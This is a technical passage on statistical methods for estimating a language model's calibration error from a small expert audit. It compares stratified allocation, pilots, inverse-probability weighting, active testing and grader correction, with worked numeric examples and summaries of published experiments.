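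Omitting the weights can bias the estimate. Suppose the auditor divides the 100 audits almost equally, 34 in group A and 33 each in B and C, and each group's observed accuracy is close to its true accuracy. About 72% of the audited answers are correct, compared with 80% of the pool, because the audit overrepresents the less accurate groups. Subtracting 0.72 from the pool's mean confidence of 0.86 gives a gap of 0.14, more than twice the true 0.0625. For the same reason, the weights $n_b/n$ in the formulas for the binned estimates become $N_b/N$.

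### What subtracting the confidence already achieves

Even without strata, an auditor can estimate $G$ more precisely by using each audited answer's own confidence. In a simple random sample of 100, the obvious estimate of $G$ is the pool's mean confidence minus the observed accuracy. Its variance in the running pool is $0.7975 \times 0.2025/100$, or about 0.00161. Averaging the residuals $c_i - y_i$ of the audited answers instead gives a variance of about 0.00144, which is 11% lower.

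The reduction comes from cancelling some of the sampling error. If the sample contains too many answers from group C, observed accuracy falls, but so does the mean confidence of the audited answers, so the difference between them changes little. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) gives its variance. For a small sample from a large pool, this is the Brier score minus the squared overall gap, all divided by the number of audits. Here that is $(0.148 - 0.0039)/100$, the same 0.00144.

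Subtracting the confidence from each verdict reduces the variance only if a straight line fitted to the verdicts against confidence has a slope above 0.5. In the running pool, the slope is about 1.05. For a model whose accuracy is 0.8 at every confidence from 0.5 to 1, subtracting the confidence would raise the variance by 13%.

Stratification removes the same chance variation by fixing the number of audits in each group. With 60, 25 and 15 audits, the variance is again about 0.00144, only 0.3% below that of the residuals from a simple random sample. An auditor who already has a random sample can therefore estimate the overall gap almost as precisely. Estimates for individual groups lose more precision, because a random sample would often include only 10 answers from group C, or as many as 20.

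### The best division for each target

Survey statisticians have long known how to divide a sample among groups to estimate an average. We derive the corresponding rules for calibration error from the variances of its estimators. In each case, the division is best when one more audit would reduce the variance by the same amount in every group. Otherwise, moving an audit from one group to another would lower the variance.

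For the overall gap, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G) = \sum_g \frac{W_g^2\sigma_g^2}{n_g},$$

where $\sigma_g^2 = a_g(1-a_g)$ is the outcome variance when all answers in a group share one confidence. One more audit in group $g$ lowers this by $W_g^2\sigma_g^2/(n_g(n_g+1))$, or roughly the square of $W_g\sigma_g/n_g$. Making that ratio equal in all groups gives

$$n_g \propto W_g\,\sigma_g.$$

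This rule is called Neyman allocation. In the running pool, the outcome standard deviations are 0.300, 0.458 and 0.497. Multiplying each by its range's share of the pool gives 0.180, 0.115 and 0.075, and dividing the 100 audits in proportion to these products gives about 49, 31 and 20. The variance is 0.00136, only about 5% below the 0.00144 under proportional allocation.

The gain from Neyman allocation is small because the standard deviations are similar. Kumar and Raj (2016) show in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* that the variance saved equals the weighted variance of the standard deviations divided by the number of audits. If accuracy were 99% in 90% of a pool and 50% in the rest, the standard deviations would differ more, and Neyman allocation would reduce the variance by about 43%.

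The same rule suits the absolute error when the direction of every group's gap is clear, because the estimate is then a sum of gaps with fixed signs. When calibration is nearly perfect, upward bias is the bigger problem. The noise floor is proportional to $\sum_g W_g\sigma_g/\sqrt{n_g}$, which is smallest when $n_g \propto (W_g\sigma_g)^{2/3}$. This allocation gives the groups about 44, 32 and 24 audits, but lowers the floor by only about 4%.

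For the squared error, the debiased estimate with pool weights is $\sum_g W_g[(c_g-\bar y_g)^2 - v_g]$. Writing $\theta_g$ for the true gap in group $g$, its variance is

$$\sum_g W_g^2\left[\frac{4\theta_g^2\sigma_g^2}{n_g} + \frac{2\sigma_g^4}{n_g(n_g-1)}\right].$$

Near perfect calibration, only the second term matters. It shrinks roughly as $1/n_g^2$, so an additional audit saves an amount proportional to $W_g^2\sigma_g^4/n_g^3$. Making this equal across groups gives

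$$n_g \propto W_g^{2/3}\,\sigma_g^{4/3},$$

or about 36, 36 and 28 audits. Group C, with 15% of the answers, gets almost twice its proportional number because its scatter does so much damage to the estimate.

When the gaps are large, the first term dominates and the best division is

$$n_g \propto W_g\,|\theta_g|\,\sigma_g.$$

In the running pool this gives about 37, 47 and 15, with one audit left over after rounding. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019) show in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* that placing audits one at a time, each where it lowers the variance most, gives the best whole-number division. By that rule, the spare audit goes to group B, whose gap is twice as large as the others'.

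Whether a gap counts as large also depends on the number of audits. The two terms are equal at about 19 audits in group A, 12 in B and 50 in C. Proportional allocation gives A and B more audits than this, and C far fewer. Minimising the full formula gives 36 audits to A, 40 to B and 24 to C.

The table compares the variances under each division with those under proportional allocation.

| Division of the 100 audits | A, B, C | Variance for overall gap | Variance for squared error |
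|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60, 25, 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best for overall gap | 49, 31, 20 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Same rule, using stated confidences | 43, 33, 24 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Squared error, near calibration | 36, 36, 28 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| Squared error, large gaps | 37, 48, 15 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Equal | 34, 33, 33 | 1.06 | 0.74 |

An auditor who wants to estimate both the overall gap and the squared error can use Neyman allocation, which is best for the gap and also reduces the variance of the squared-error estimate by 22%. The division designed for squared error near calibration reduces that variance by 29%, about as much as adding 27 audits under proportional allocation would. But the standard deviation of the estimate falls only from 0.0074 to 0.0062, which is still larger than the true squared error of 0.0044.

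### Planning without knowing the accuracies

All these rules depend on the true accuracies, which the auditor is trying to learn. The simplest substitute for $\sigma_g$ is $\sqrt{c_g(1-c_g)}$, the standard deviation the group would have if the model were calibrated. In the running pool, this substitution changes the division for the overall gap from 49, 31 and 20 to 43, 33 and 24. The model is overconfident, so the substitute is too low in every group, most of all in A. Even so, the table shows that this division keeps most of the gain for the overall gap and does slightly better for the squared error.

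A poor allocation makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) also uses stated confidences to plan an allocation, and notes that its large-sample coverage guarantee holds whether or not those confidences are calibrated.

The loss of precision can be serious when a model is badly overconfident at the top of its range. Suppose half of a pool has confidence 0.99 and half has 0.70. Allocating 100 audits according to the stated confidences puts 18 in the 0.99 half and 82 in the 0.70 half. If the answers at 0.99 are right only 80% of the time, the variance for the overall gap is 55% higher than with 50 audits in each half, because few audits went to the half where the model was most overconfident.

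One precaution is to treat every confidence above 0.9 as 0.9 when planning. In this example, that assigns 40 audits to the answers at 0.99 and 60 to the others. Compared with an equal split, the variance is 1% higher if the model is overconfident and 15% lower if the answers at 0.99 are right 99% of the time. The uncapped plan would lower the variance by 29% in the second case, so the cap gives up about half of the possible reduction to avoid a large increase if the model is overconfident.

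### Pilot audits

A pilot audit checks a few answers from each stratum to estimate the outcome standard deviations, which are then used to divide the remaining audits. By Kumar and Raj's earlier formula, even knowing the true accuracies in the running pool would reduce the variance of the overall gap estimate by only 1.5% compared with planning from stated confidences, so a pilot is hardly worth doing there.

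A small pilot can also cause a group to get no further audits. If the pilot audits seven answers from group A, there is a 48% chance that all seven are correct. The group's estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and Neyman allocation would assign it no more audits, even though it holds 60% of the pool. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) describes the same failure in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. In simulations based on four field experiments, dividing the main sample according to a pilot of 30 led to an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine settings, because one group sometimes got no observations.

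A pilot can do harm even when its verdicts aren't unanimous. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) compares this approach with an equal split between two groups with normally distributed outcomes. With a pilot of 20, the equal split was better unless one group's standard deviation was at least 1.43 times the other's. With a pilot of 50, the threshold was 1.23. Expert verdicts are not normally distributed, so these exact thresholds don't apply here, but the ratio of standard deviations between groups B and C is only 1.09, far too small for such a pilot to be useful.

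There are several ways to make a pilot safer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds one success and one failure to each pilot count before computing an allocation for a different estimation problem. For seven correct answers out of seven, this gives an estimated accuracy of 8/9 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.31, close to the true 0.30. Yamin instead computes a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and, when there are two groups, applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. A small pilot gives wide intervals, so the allocation stays near an equal split until there is good evidence to change it.

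Yamin suggests using about $n^{2/3}$ of $n$ observations for the pilot, or about 22 audits out of 100. Yu and colleagues instead use a fixed fraction of the audits. They prove that the extra variance from imperfect allocation shrinks nearly as fast as $1/n^2$, while the total variance shrinks only as $1/n$, so imperfect allocation matters little in a very large audit. Neither result guarantees that a pilot will give a more precise estimate than having no pilot when there are 100 verdicts.

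Reusing pilot verdicts in the final estimate can bias it. Suppose group A gets no further audits if its first seven answers are correct, and 40 more otherwise. A perfect pilot then leaves the estimate at 100%, while 40 new verdicts pull a lower pilot result toward the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 90%, the estimate averages 94%, and the model looks better calibrated than it is. Averaging the pilot and main results with weights fixed before the pilot avoids this bias, as long as every group gets some audits in both phases.

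### Choosing the ranges

As with bins, each common confidence value can have its own stratum. When confidences are spread out, the auditor has to choose boundaries, and can do so using only the confidences. Fogliato and colleagues prove that if the confidences equal the true chances of being correct, the best strata for estimating accuracy under proportional allocation minimise the total squared distance between each confidence and its stratum's mean, which is the criterion used in k-means, a standard clustering method. Yu and colleagues argue that when confidences are unreliable, strata with equal numbers of answers are the safest choice. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) also recommends equal-sized strata, based on simulations with online comments.

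A few strata are usually enough for estimating the overall gap. If confidences are spread evenly, two equal strata capture 75% of their variance and five capture 96%, so more strata can add little. Estimating calibration error can require narrower ranges, because gaps of opposite sign cancel within a stratum just as they do within a bin. The confidences don't need to be well calibrated. For example, a model that overstated every confidence by the same amount would produce the same strata. Choi and colleagues propose using self-reported confidence only to divide answers into strata and estimating accuracy from the verdicts in each one.

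Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, require at least two audits per stratum, which is also the minimum for computing the debiased squared error. They suggest five to ten strata, or fewer for small budgets, and warn that two observations don't give a stable standard error. With 100 audits, a minimum of ten per stratum is more sensible, since it keeps the standard deviation of each stratum's observed accuracy below 0.16.

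In the content-moderation simulations, pilots helped, especially when the outcome of interest was rare, but they wasted more samples as the number of strata grew. Ten pilot audits in each of ten strata would use up the whole budget of 100.

The auditor should fix the range boundaries, the number of audits and the random draw before seeing any verdicts. Moving a boundary afterwards to separate right from wrong answers would create differences between ranges that exist only in the audited sample. Using the same ranges for sampling and for the binned estimate keeps the calculation simple, because every answer within a range has the same weight.

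### When decisions depend on a few confident answers

Suppose a hospital acts on a model's answers without further review only if their confidence is 0.99, and that 500 of the 10,000 answers in the pool qualify. A simple random audit of 100 answers would include five of these on average, and two or fewer about 12% of the time. If the model were wrong on 10% of the 500, auditing five of them would find no mistakes 59% of the time.

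If 50 of the 100 audits go to this stratum and the expert finds all 50 answers correct, the one-sided 95% lower limit on accuracy is 0.94, compared with 0.55 after five correct answers out of five. With one mistake among the 50, the limit falls to 0.91. A model that was wrong 10% of the time would get all 50 right in only about one of every 200 such samples.

Even if the expert found no errors, the true error rate could therefore be nearly 6%, about six times the 1% implied by a confidence of 0.99. Adjusting for the expert having checked a tenth of the stratum raises the lower limit on accuracy only to 0.946. The audit can rule out gross overconfidence at 0.99, but it can't confirm the stated figure.

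This division does not follow from the formulas for the overall gap. Neyman allocation minimises the error of an average over all answers. It would assign the 500 answers about one audit if they are almost always correct, because they make up only 5% of the pool and their outcomes would hardly vary. The hospital cares about their accuracy for a reason other than their effect on that average.

Reserving half the audits makes the estimate for the whole pool less precise. If the other 9,500 answers resemble the running pool, the standard error of the overall gap rises from about 0.037 to 0.051. This loss of precision is reasonable if nobody acts on the other answers without checking them. If the hospital also used those answers, the auditor would have to judge how much each purpose matters, because a variance formula can't determine that.

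### Experiments with accuracy and calibration error

Most experiments on dividing audits measure how well the sample estimates accuracy. Kumar and Raj tested three classifiers on large labelled datasets and repeated each simulated audit 3,000 times. The table gives the reduction, compared with simple random sampling, in the labels needed for an average error of one percentage point.

| Dataset | Proportional | Equal | Pilot, then Neyman |
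|---|---|---|---|
| rcv1 (news articles) | 23% | 58.5% | 59% |
| epsilon (machine-learning challenge) | 12.5% | 16% | 23% |
| News20 (newsgroup posts) | 16% | 22% | 27% |

On rcv1, equal allocation reduced the number of labels required from 284 to 118, and the pilot gave almost no further benefit. But on epsilon, equal allocation made the estimates less precise than simple random sampling for every way of forming strata except one, which used strata of equal size, so that equal and proportional allocation were the same. Equal allocation is therefore risky, while proportional allocation does no worse than simple random sampling as long as the strata are large.

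The pilots used ten labels per stratum, and six or seven strata generally worked best, so a pilot took 60 to 70 labels before the auditor could allocate any. When the total budget was small, raising the pilot to 20 labels per stratum made the results clearly worse. Updating the allocation after each small batch reduced the variance by a further 5% to 18%.

In a broader test in 2024, Fogliato and colleagues estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a benchmark of image-classification tasks. They divided each dataset into ten strata by predicted correctness, using either CLIP's own confidence or that of a larger version of the model. In the three tasks they highlight, stratification reduced the number of labels needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10, about fivefold on another task, and not at all on the third.

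A tenfold saving requires predictions that explain about 90% of the variance in correctness, but in the running pool, confidence explains only 11%. An auditor who has only a language model's stated confidence should expect savings closer to the lower end of the range. Predictions from a second, stronger model could help more, and in these experiments they made proportional allocation more precise on every task.

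Proportional allocation was never worse than simple random sampling, but Neyman allocation sometimes was. On one image dataset, Neyman allocation assigned too few labels to the stratum with predictions close to 1, where correctness varied considerably. On another, it did better than proportional allocation by moving labels away from confident answers that were nearly all correct. Subtracting uncalibrated predictions in a simple random sample also made some estimates substantially worse.

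When Fogliato and colleagues calibrated the larger model's predictions first, Neyman allocation was at least as good as simple random sampling on every task, but they used half of each labelled dataset to do this. An auditor with 100 verdicts can't do the same, and someone who already had enough labels to calibrate the confidences would have little need for the audit. Fogliato and colleagues' general recommendation, proportional allocation with k-means strata, doesn't depend on calibration.

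*Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that measured calibration error itself. It estimated the binned ECE of five image and text classifiers from 20, 50 or 100 labels, using ten equal-mass bins and treating the ECE on the full test set as the true value. One method sampled at random, and the other chose the bin for each new label by how much the label would reduce uncertainty about the bins' accuracies. Both started from a weak assumption that the model was calibrated, which had the weight of two labels per bin. The table gives the average error with 100 labels, as a percentage of the true ECE.

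| Dataset | Random sampling | Chosen bins |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet (images) | 40.8% | 22.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.6% | 36.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| DBpedia (text) | 125.9% | 60.9% |

Choosing which bins to sample roughly halved the error on three datasets and increased it on two, with both 20 and 50 labels. It helped where the error of random sampling was large compared with the true ECE. This is consistent with a better division mainly reducing noise, although five classifiers are too few to establish that. The method was also designed to estimate the accuracy in each bin, not the ECE, and the formulas for the squared error show that the best division can differ between the two.

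The prior for each bin's accuracy often mattered as much as the choice of bins. With 20 labels on CIFAR-100, replacing a prior centred on an accuracy of 0.5 with one centred on the stated confidence reduced the error from 76.7% to 26.4%. In a bin with two labels, a prior centred on the stated confidence and given the weight of two labels halves the observed gap between confidence and accuracy. This removes much of the noise but also halves any real gap, so it would favour the model's developer in an audit meant to expose overconfidence.

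## Unequal selection, adaptive audits and automatic graders

Stratified sampling gives every answer in a confidence range the same chance of selection. An auditor who can predict which answers are wrong, perhaps because a second model disagrees with them, can instead vary that chance from answer to answer. The auditor can also revise the chances after each verdict, or have a program grade the whole pool and use the expert's verdicts to correct the grades. All three approaches can estimate the overall gap without bias, but poor predictions can make them less precise than a plain random sample.

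### Weighting each verdict by its chance of selection

The inclusion probability $\pi_i$ is the chance that the audit includes answer $i$. The auditor sets it before seeing any verdicts and can base it on anything known about the answer. If $S$ is the set of audited answers, the estimate of the overall gap is

$$\hat G = \frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{c_i-y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An answer with an inclusion probability of 0.01 enters one audit in a hundred and then counts 100 times, so on average it counts once. The same holds for every answer, which makes the estimate unbiased as long as no probability is zero. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The stratified estimate is the special case where every answer in a stratum has the same probability, $n_g/N_g$.

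Suppose the auditor decides on each answer independently and wants $n$ audits on average. Raising $\pi_i$ slightly lowers the variance by an amount proportional to the answer's expected squared residual divided by $\pi_i^2$. The best probabilities make this benefit equal for all answers:

$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{(c_i-p_i)^2 + p_i(1-p_i)},$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the answer is correct, given everything the auditor knows about it. In the running pool, the best probabilities are 0.0081 in group A, 0.0125 in B and 0.0133 in C. They reproduce Neyman allocation, because the auditor knows nothing about these answers except their confidence. Fogliato and colleagues leave out unequal probabilities for a similar reason: they add little to Neyman allocation when there are many strata.

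Unequal weights usually reduce precision. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_{i\in S} w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i\in S} w_i^2}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose an auditor who worries about low confidences checks 30 answers from A, 25 from B and 45 from C. The weights are 200, 100 and 33, and the effective sample size is 67. The formula for this size assumes that residuals vary equally at every weight. The audit is about as precise as 83 equally weighted verdicts, because residuals vary least in group A, which has the largest weight. The formula also understates the precision of audits that use the variance-minimising probabilities. It gives 95, but those audits are about as precise as 105 verdicts sampled with equal probabilities.

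### When one verdict moves the estimate by ten points

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.90 for all 10,000 answers in a pool, and a screening program flags 500 of them as suspicious. The auditor draws 90 of the flagged answers and only 10 of the other 9,500. Each flagged answer in the sample then has a weight of 5.6, and each unflagged one has a weight of 950.

The expert finds half of the 90 flagged answers correct, which contributes 0.02 to the estimated gap. The rest of that estimate depends on the ten unflagged answers.

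| Wrong answers among the 10 unflagged | Estimated overall gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.075 |
| 1 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.115 |

Each of these ten verdicts can move the estimate by 9.5 percentage points, 171 times as much as a verdict on a flagged answer. If the unflagged answers are 90% accurate, the true gap is 0.02 and all three results are quite likely. The estimate is unbiased, but it has an effective sample size of 11 and a standard deviation of 0.090, compared with 0.032 for a simple random sample of 100.

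The usual remedy is to set a minimum inclusion probability. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the targeted probabilities with equal ones, giving the targeted ones 70% of the weight. In this example, the mixture would select about 65 flagged and 35 unflagged answers and reduce the standard deviation to 0.048. This is still worse than a simple random sample, because the flagged answers make up too little of the pool to justify so many audits. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) chooses the mixture by estimating how good the predictions are.

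### Checking only suspicious answers

Suppose the auditor checks only flagged answers and reports their average residual. Half of the flagged answers are correct, so the estimated gap is 0.40, twenty times the true value. Weighting can't correct this, because the unflagged answers had no chance of selection. Choi and colleagues give bounds on what can be inferred from such verdicts alone. If the expert checked all 500 flagged answers and found 250 correct, the accuracy of the whole pool could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%.

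Selecting at random but ignoring the weights is almost as bad. With one wrong answer among the ten unflagged, the earlier audit finds 54 of 100 answers correct, which suggests a gap of 0.36. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) show the same failure with an image classifier. They chose images with probability proportional to the classifier's uncertainty and averaged the losses without weights, which clearly overestimated its error. They expect the bias to be larger for overconfident models, so it could also distort comparisons between models.

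Choosing answers by their confidence alone is less harmful. All answers at a given confidence then have the same chance of selection, so their observed accuracy still estimates $a(c)$, and the auditor only has to reweight the confidence levels to match their proportions in the pool. But if the auditor favours answers that look odd or differ from another model's, observed accuracy will probably be too low at every confidence. The auditor therefore needs to record each answer's inclusion probability.

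### Squared and absolute error need more than weights

Even when weighting makes a bin's estimated gap unbiased, the square of that estimate is still too large on average by the estimate's variance, as it is with equal weights. In the example with 90 flagged and 10 unflagged answers, the true squared gap is 0.0004, but the weighted estimate of it averages 0.0085. With a simple random sample of 100, the estimate would average 0.0015. The auditor has to subtract an estimate of the variance that accounts for the unequal selection.

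The pair form of the debiased estimate does this directly. For a bin with $N_b$ answers in the pool and audited set $S_b$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N_b(N_b-1)}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S_b\\ i\ne j}}\frac{r_i r_j}{\pi_{ij}},$$

where $r_i$ is again an answer's residual and $\pi_{ij}$ is the chance that the audit includes both answers. If selections are independent, $\pi_{ij}$ is the product $\pi_i\pi_j$. A pair of unflagged answers would then have a weight of about 900,000, and a pair of flagged ones a weight of 31.

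Wang and colleagues study averages over pairs, a type of U-statistic, and find that the products used as pair weights can greatly inflate the variance in small samples. They reduce the variance by dividing by the sum of the pair weights instead of the number of pairs, which introduces a small bias. They also show that the best selection probabilities for estimating a mean are generally not the best for estimating an average over pairs.

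They don't consider calibration error, but their result implies that an answer's influence on the squared error is proportional to the gap in its bin, so an auditor should favour bins with large gaps. Their confidence intervals rely on the influence varying between answers. In a perfectly calibrated model the influence is zero for every answer, so the intervals aren't valid for that model's squared error.

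The absolute error still has no exact correction, and its noise floor rises with the standard deviation of the weighted gap. If the model in the flagged example were perfectly calibrated, its binned ECE would average about 0.065 under that design and 0.024 under simple random sampling.

The held-out estimate is the easiest to adapt to unequal selection. Once the recalibration function has fixed the signs, the estimate is an ordinary average, so the auditor can divide each term by its inclusion probability and the result is still a lower bound on average. This works only if the auditor sets the probabilities before the audit, because if earlier verdicts influence later selections, a held-out verdict may affect which answers the auditor uses to fit the function.

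### Active testing

Active testing is the name Kossen and colleagues give to choosing answers one at a time and updating the selection probabilities after each verdict. At step $m$, the auditor chooses answer $i_m$ from the $N-m+1$ unaudited answers with probability $q_m$. The estimate of the overall gap after $n$ verdicts is

$$\hat G = \frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m\,(c_{i_m}-y_{i_m}), \qquad v_m = 1+\frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

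If every remaining answer is equally likely to be chosen next, $q_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ and all the weights are 1. In an audit of 100 answers from 10,000, an answer chosen with a tenth of that probability gets a weight of 9.9 if it is chosen first and 10 if it is chosen last.

The estimate is unbiased because it combines $n$ unbiased estimates, one from each step, with weights $v_m$. Before step $m$, the auditor knows the residuals of $m-1$ answers. Dividing the next residual by $q_m$ gives an unbiased estimate of the sum of all the remaining ones, and adding the known residuals gives an estimate for the whole pool. This argument applies to each step separately, so $q_m$ may depend on any earlier verdict.

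The best probability of selecting an answer next is proportional to the size of its residual. The residual depends on the unknown verdict, so the auditor needs a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the verdict. Kossen and colleagues used ensembles of neural networks as surrogates to estimate the loss of image classifiers. Their method, active testing, needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

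The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. In an experiment with 250 training images, choosing images by a standard network's own uncertainty was worse than random sampling, while a random forest worked better than any other surrogate. In another experiment, a network's own uncertainty underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude, so the audit would rarely have selected them. An auditor who relies on stated confidence could also miss such mistakes, which are the ones a calibration audit most needs to find.

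Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (*Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, 2026) found that random sampling beat standard active testing on both of their image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted losses poorly. They also derive confidence intervals for the sequential estimate, since ordinary bootstrap intervals ignore the dependence between successive selections and so have no coverage guarantee. The new intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, and the experiments used up to 500 labels, so the support for using these intervals in audits of 100 is weaker.

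### Active Bayesian assessment

In Ji and colleagues' calibration experiment, the adaptive method models the accuracy of each confidence bin with a Beta distribution. The starting distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(2c_b,\,2(1-c_b))$, where $c_b$ is the bin's mean confidence. Each correct answer adds 1 to the first parameter, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the second.

The next answer to audit is drawn at random from the bin where the expected reduction in variance, multiplied by the bin's share of the pool, is largest. Here is the calculation after the 100 verdicts of the running audit.

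| Group | Distribution of accuracy | Standard deviation | Expected benefit of one more audit (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(56.9, 5.1) | 0.035 | 1.1 |
| B | Beta(18.6, 8.4) | 0.087 | 6.8 |
| C | Beta(9.2, 7.8) | 0.117 | 11.5 |

Group C would therefore get the next audit. The table uses each distribution's mean, but Ji and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which draws a random accuracy from each distribution and calculates the benefit from that draw. The randomness makes the method less likely to neglect a bin because of a few misleading early verdicts.

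In the long run, this rule gives each bin a number of audits proportional to $\sqrt{W_b\,a_b(1-a_b)}$, where $W_b$ is the bin's share of the pool. With 100 audits in the running pool, the three bins get about 36, 35 and 29, which is almost the same as the best division for the squared error near perfect calibration.

The auditor can estimate the binned ECE by comparing the mean of each Beta distribution with the stated confidence, which gives 0.056 for the running audit. Drawing random accuracies from the distributions and averaging the resulting ECEs gives a higher value, about 0.07, because the draws add noise to the gaps. The Bayesian calculation is still valid under adaptive selection if the auditor accepts the starting distribution, but it doesn't guarantee coverage over repeated audits.

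Adaptive selection helped more when Ji and colleagues searched for a model's weakest categories. Identifying the image class in which a classifier's predictions were least accurate took labels for 95% of the ImageNet test set with random sampling and 9% with adaptive sampling. On the text dataset DBpedia, however, adaptive sampling needed more labels than random sampling, 12% compared with 8%. Even 9% of the ImageNet test set is more than 4,000 labels, so a small expert audit couldn't search that many categories.

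### Strata from a smaller model's answers

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a smaller model to predict which questions a larger one will find difficult:

1. The smaller model answers each question ten times. A program groups answers with the same meaning and computes their semantic entropy, which is zero if all ten agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. If seven answers agree on one meaning and three on another, the entropy is 0.61.
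2. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size.
3. Each stratum gets audits in proportion to its size times $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75$, where $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that have the most common meaning.
4. The auditor draws questions at random within each stratum, checks the larger model's answers and weights the observed accuracies by stratum size.

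Because of the added 0.75, no stratum's sampling rate can exceed another's by more than two thirds. A stratum where the smaller model is consistently wrong therefore still gets a reasonable number of audits.

Liu and colleagues simulated 3,000 audits for each setting on four benchmarks with answer keys. The larger models came from the Qwen and GPT-5.4 families. With 70 labels, the mean squared error of the accuracy estimate was up to 28% lower than with uniform random sampling, which means the typical error was up to about 15% lower. The next table compares the number of labels needed for equal precision.

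| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Liu and colleagues' method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic questions) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error by 9% and the full method reduced it by 16%, averaged over five budgets from 50 to 800 labels. But small differences between methods are unreliable. With 100 labels, the method appeared to beat the theoretically best allocation for the same strata by five percentage points, probably because of simulation noise.

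Liu and colleagues also tested active testing with 100 labels, weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability. One version predicted difficulty from the smaller model's uncertainty about individual words, and the other from its semantic entropy. Neither beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They attribute this to questions on which the smaller model is confident but the larger one is uncertain. Such questions have a low selection probability, so they get a very large weight if the audit includes them. Kossen and colleagues' successes show that inverse weighting can work, but it needs better predictions of difficulty than stratification does.

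These experiments measure accuracy, not calibration. The saving carries over directly to the overall gap, because mean confidence is known. A similar benefit for the squared and absolute errors is only an inference. Each confidence range would contain answers from several entropy strata with different weights, and the strata might not separate answers by the size of their calibration gap.

### Correcting automatic grades with expert verdicts

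An automatic grader can grade the whole pool, but its average error carries over into the estimate. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of the correct answers in the running pool and 33% of the wrong ones. It agrees with the expert on about 92% of answers, but it accepts 84.8% of the pool, while the true accuracy is 79.75%. Using its grades alone would give an overall gap of 0.012 instead of 0.0625, missing about four fifths of the model's overconfidence. Grading more answers this way would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias.

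*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a simulation in which an estimate made without expert labels overstated the share of positive cases by 0.21 when the automatic judgments separated the two classes weakly. With expert labels for 10% of items, prediction-powered inference was approximately unbiased and its intervals had the intended coverage.

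Prediction-powered inference uses the audited answers to measure the grader's average error, then subtracts that error from the estimate for the whole pool. Suppose the grader accepts 85 of the 100 answers in the running audit, and the expert finds 80 of the 100 correct. The grader's pass rate is 5 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected accuracy is $0.848 - 0.05 = 0.798$ and the corrected gap is $0.86 - 0.798 = 0.062$.

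The precision of this correction depends on how consistently the grader agrees with the expert. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the correction is unbiased at any sample size and gives its variance. Suppose the 85 answers the grader accepted include 78 of the 80 the expert marked correct and 7 of the 20 the expert marked wrong. The standard error of the gap is then 0.030, compared with 0.038 from the expert's verdicts alone, and the 95% interval is about 0.004 to 0.120. This interval barely excludes zero and relies on a normal approximation with only nine disagreements.

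A more general version controls how much the grader counts. Let $r_i = c_i-y_i$ be the expert residual and $\tilde r_i = c_i - z_i$ the grader residual, where $z_i$ is the automatic grade. For a simple random audit, the estimate is

$$\hat G(\lambda) = \frac1n\sum_{i\in S} r_i - \lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\tilde r_i - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde r_i\right).$$

The bracketed term measures how much the audited answers differ from the pool in their automatic grades. It averages zero over repeated audits, so subtracting any fixed multiple of it introduces no bias. As Fogliato and colleagues point out, this is the difference estimator again, with automatic grades as the predictions.

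With the best $\lambda$, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of residual. A correlation of 0.7 leaves 51% of the variance, so 100 audits estimate the overall gap as precisely as $100/0.51 \approx 196$ audits would without the grader. The invented grader has almost exactly this correlation. The equivalent number of audits would be 133 at a correlation of 0.5 and 526 at 0.9.

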